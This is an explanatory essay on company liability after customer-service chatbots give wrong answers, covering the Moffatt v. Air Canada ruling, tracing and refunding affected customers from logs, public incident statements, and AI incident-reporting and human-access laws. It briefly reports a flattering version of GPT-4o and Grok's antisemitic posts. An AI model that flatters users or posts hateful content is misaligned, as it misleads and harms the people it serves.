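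Courts don't have to follow the Moffatt decision. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats it as a small step from older cases about pre-programmed tools. Lawyers elsewhere mostly expect their own courts to agree with it. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think South African judges may well reason the same way, although no reported case there has tested this.

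The ruling settles less about LLM chatbots than its fame suggests. The claim Rivers allowed requires negligence, so a wrong answer alone doesn't make a company liable, even though he wrote that Air Canada is responsible for all the information on its website. He found negligence largely because the airline explained so little and didn't even describe its chatbot. ChatGPT came out 19 days after Moffatt's conversation, so that chatbot may well have been scripted, in which case somebody at the airline wrote or approved the wrong sentence. If an LLM invents a policy despite careful testing and monitoring, and the deployer corrects the error quickly, the deployer could argue that it took reasonable care. It would need records of that care, and nobody knows yet whether a court would accept the argument.

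In a 2025 case with different facts, a court in the US state of Georgia instead rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the false answer had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he didn't believe the answer. Such a warning probably protects a deployer much less when a customer asks a shop's chatbot about the shop's own returns policy, because the customer has good reason to think the shop knows its policy.

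New York City has sued CarGurus, a car-comparison site, partly over an AI chatbot that the city calls misleading, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

### Customers who never complained

By February 2023 Air Canada knew that its chatbot was giving a wrong instruction. Other grieving passengers had presumably read it too, but the tribunal could compensate only Moffatt, who had brought the claim.

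The retailer had a similar fault when its assistant told 300 customers to pay £40 to have damaged furniture collected, although collection should have been free. If customers complained as rarely as New Yorkers rated their city's chatbot (about 3% of the time), the retailer would hear from nine of them. It could apologise, refund those nine a total of £360 and keep the other £11,640. A company that compensates only people who complain profits from mistakes in its own favour, so it has less reason to look for them.

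Staff can find the other affected customers from the log, which records which documents the model received for each reply. Suppose it received the outdated policy for 2,400 replies, and an LLM judge flags 300 of them as mentioning the charge. Staff then check the judge by reading 300 of the remaining 2,100. If they find no mistakes, the rule of three implies that the judge probably missed less than 1% of the 2,100, or about 21 customers.

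Next they compare the list with the payment records. Perhaps 180 customers paid, 40 phoned and got a clerk to waive the charge, and 80 never sent the furniture back. The retailer refunds £40 to the card of each customer who paid, without making anyone fill in a form, which comes to £7,200. The 80 who gave up have probably lost more, since some of them are living with a broken table or have thrown it away. The retailer should offer them the refund or replacement they were originally entitled to, not a £40 voucher, even if the deadline has passed.

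How much of this is possible depends on what the retailer kept.

| What survives | How to find the customers | Who gets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations and document names | Search for replies that used the old policy, then read them | Very few |
| Document names and order numbers, but no text | Take everyone whose reply used the old policy and whose item arrived damaged | People who asked without giving an order number |
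| Payment records only | Refund everyone who paid for collection of a damaged item | Everyone who gave up because of the charge |
| Nothing | Publish a notice and wait for claims | Probably most of them |

Refunding everyone who paid works better than it might seem, because including a few people whom a clerk overcharged by mistake costs the retailer almost nothing. If the assistant had instead given wrong advice to people who were only browsing, the retailer might have no record of who they were.

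Moffatt had a screenshot, but few customers take one. A retailer that has deleted its copy of a conversation is in a weak position to demand proof. For small sums, it should believe customers. It could also offer to email every customer a copy of the chat.

#### When the chatbot promised too much

The 100-night mattress promise is more difficult, because customers who received it may have lost nothing. Rivers's principle was to put the customer in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Someone who bought the mattress because of the promise should therefore be allowed to return it. So should someone who had already bought it and waited until day 50, past the real 30-day limit, because the assistant told them they could. But a customer who asked out of curiosity and kept the mattress has nothing to recover.

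To sort people into these groups, the retailer has to ask them what they would have done, which takes staff time, and some may give whichever answer benefits them. If the assistant made the promise only seven times, the retailer should honour all seven. Sorting may be worth the trouble when there are 7,000 promises, though the retailer will then have to explain to many customers why it isn't keeping its word.

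#### Writing to them

The message should state the chatbot's wrong answer, the correct answer, what the retailer has done about the error, and how to reach a person who can do more. It should leave out the rest of the conversation because families may share email accounts. The man who wrote that he wouldn't be around to sit on his sofa might not want his household to read that in a message about collection charges.

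### What to publish

If the retailer can reach everyone affected, a public statement is mostly a courtesy. It becomes necessary when some of them are unknown, or when other companies may have the same fault. For the £40 charge, a useful one could be this short:

> From 2 March to 1 April, our returns assistant told about 300 customers whose furniture had arrived damaged to pay £40 for collection, which is free in these cases. The assistant was using an old returns policy that we had failed to delete. We found the mistake on 1 April and removed the policy that day. We have refunded the 180 people who paid and written to everyone else on our list. We may have missed about 20 people. If you could be one of them, please phone us. You don't need a copy of the conversation. We now delete each old policy when we publish a new one, and on 1 June we will report whether this has worked.

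The most useful details in a public account of the incident are how long the fault lasted, how many people it reached, and how many of them the company may have failed to identify, though a company would prefer to leave these out. Readers can use the dates to work out whether the fault affected them, and other deployers can use the cause to check their own documents. If the retailer doesn't know the cause yet, it should say so and give a date for the next update, because withdrawing a confident first explanation is embarrassing.

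Companies that publish accounts of incidents vary in how much they admit. In its report on the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI dated each step and conceded that some testers had felt uneasy. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts, it quoted the instructions it blamed but omitted another line it had removed at about the same time.

### Who must report, and to whom

The main AI laws with reporting duties were written for more dangerous systems than a returns assistant. These are the duties in force or pending in December 2026.

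| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom | How soon | Does it reach the returns assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (mostly without effect until 2 December 2027) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
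| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary, but supports a binding duty in Article 55) | Signatories that provide the most capable models | Serious incidents involving the model | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | No |
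| California's SB 243 (in force, first reports due July 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots | How often they referred users to crisis services, and their procedures for suicidal users | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Once a year | No, it exempts bots used only for customer service |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | Safety incidents | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |

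The EU postponed much of its AI Act in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the main group of high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so formally it may already apply. However, the postponed sections include the rule that makes a system high-risk, and without that rule the reporting duty applies to hardly anything.

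Guidance on Article 73 has also been slow. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) reports that the European Commission published a draft in September 2025. When the Commission proposed the postponement that November, it still listed the guidance as in preparation. A company should therefore treat the draft as a guide to the Commission's thinking and check for a final version before relying on it.

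None of the five applies to an ordinary customer-service chatbot, but one of them could easily apply to another system the same retailer owns. For example, software that screens its job applicants would be high-risk under the EU Act. The company that supplies the chatbot's model may also have duties, but it can only report an incident at the retailer if the retailer tells it about one.

The laws most likely to make the retailer report something are older and don't mention AI. If the assistant gives a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer usually has 72 hours to tell the regulator under British data protection law. Once the retailer knows that its dressers are dangerous, British product safety rules require it to notify the authorities immediately, even if the customer reported the drawer only to the chatbot.

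### New rules on reaching a person

Two recent measures cover customer-service chatbots, but mainly concern access to a human. California's AB 1609 applies from January 2027 to businesses with more than $500 million a year in revenue. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), a company must not present its chatbot as human. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort to provide one within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Customers can't sue under AB 1609 themselves, according to Faisal's *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (2026).

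New York City proposed a broader rule on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that it would apply to any company doing business in the city and to any customer service in which technology handles all or substantially all of the communication, including old-fashioned phone menus. Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for the third and later violations. The city held a hearing on 19 November, and the comment period ends in December.

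Under the proposal described in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), a business would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine. If it offered no way to reach a person, the city would presume that it was breaking the rule unless the business proved otherwise. One step, such as pressing 0, should put the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. When nobody is free, the business could offer something such as an email address or a callback, so a small furniture shop could comply without hiring a night shift.

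Repeatedly and unreasonably giving customers irrelevant or wrong answers would also become a deceptive practice. One false promise about a mattress probably wouldn't count, but making the same promise to hundreds of people might. Violators would owe restitution to the people they had harmed, and a company without logs would struggle to identify those people. Under the proposal, relying on a technology would also be no defence to any rule the city's consumer department enforces. That would put the best-known part of *Moffatt* into the city's regulations, so it would no longer depend on one small-claims decision.

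At least once a year, businesses would also have to count how many conversations the system resolved without a transfer to a person, and how many involved a customer who had already used it in the past 72 hours. The first figure alone would make a bad chatbot look better than it is, because a customer who gives up looks much like one who got an answer. The second includes some of those who gave up and came back. Neither figure covers what happens after a transfer. Chatbots Behaving Badly, the site that published Brinsa's article, points out that the required logs would record whether a customer reached a person but not whether that person corrected the charge.

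The city has some evidence that the problem is worst where money is involved. In its justification, it uses a 2023 survey by the research company Gartner, which Brinsa cites. Customers who used a chatbot got returns and cancellations resolved 58% of the time but billing disputes only 17% of the time. Many of those chatbots were probably scripted, so the figures may not describe current chatbots.

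CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, opposed an earlier version of AB 1609, arguing that it would raise costs for companies and customers and could make service worse. Service could get worse if companies met the 15-minute target with staff who have no authority to fix problems. Rules like this still help when the chatbot doesn't recognise that a case is difficult, because the customer often does and can ask for a person.

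### Should deployers have to report incidents?

A law could go further and make every deployer report its chatbot's failures. The best argument for this is that no single deployer sees enough failures to recognize a pattern. Suppose 500 shops rent the same model, and an update makes it invent a refund rule once a month at each. Each shop would see one odd case a month and fix it, but a regulator that received all 500 reports would see that they shared one fault and could ask the provider to repair it for everybody.

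Voluntary disclosure also lets the company that has the most to hide choose whether to disclose. American companies left nearly all the known AI incidents out of their filings to the securities regulator, although the press had already covered them.

Reporting is a burden, though, and it falls hardest on small firms. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected to a different set of AI bills before New York's city council on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. He argued that their broad definitions could capture routine customer-service software, that some would require companies to meet standards that hadn't been written yet, and that overlapping penalties and lawsuits would create substantial legal risk. The Chamber represents the companies that would have to comply, but its point about definitions is fair. If "incident"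 included every wrong answer, the retailer would have to report even trivial errors such as spelling mistakes.

Legal exposure can also discourage a company from being open about failures, just as it can discourage reviewers from putting objections in writing. The employee honestly admitted the "misleading words" to Moffatt, and the decision against the airline included that admission. Staff who see this happen may search less carefully for failures. Most of the deadlines in the table start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that never reads its logs may never have to report anything.

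Ranking companies by the raw number of failures they report would penalize those that monitor their chatbots more closely. Suppose two retailers' chatbots each fail ten times a day. One retailer checks every conversation, catches eight failures a day and reports 240 a month. The other has no monitoring and reports none. A newspaper that compared them by number of reports would rank the first retailer as worse.

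Lawmakers can reduce these problems when they draft the reporting duty. They could require each company to report how many conversations it checked as well as how many failures it found, which would show when a company found no failures because it hadn't looked for them. They could also protect people who report. NASA collects confidential safety reports from American pilots, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot reported promptly. A similar scheme for chatbots could prevent reports from being used as evidence in court while still allowing harmed customers to bring claims against the company.

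Ordinary deployers' duty to report incidents should probably be narrow. It could cover deaths, serious injuries and faults that cost many customers money, and leave single wrong refunds for the company and the customer to settle. Large companies could also report yearly figures like those in New York's proposal, mostly from logs they should have anyway. It is reasonable to ask the small furniture shop to fill in one page after a serious incident, but requiring a monthly report on a chatbot with 200 conversations a day might persuade the owner to stop looking for failures.
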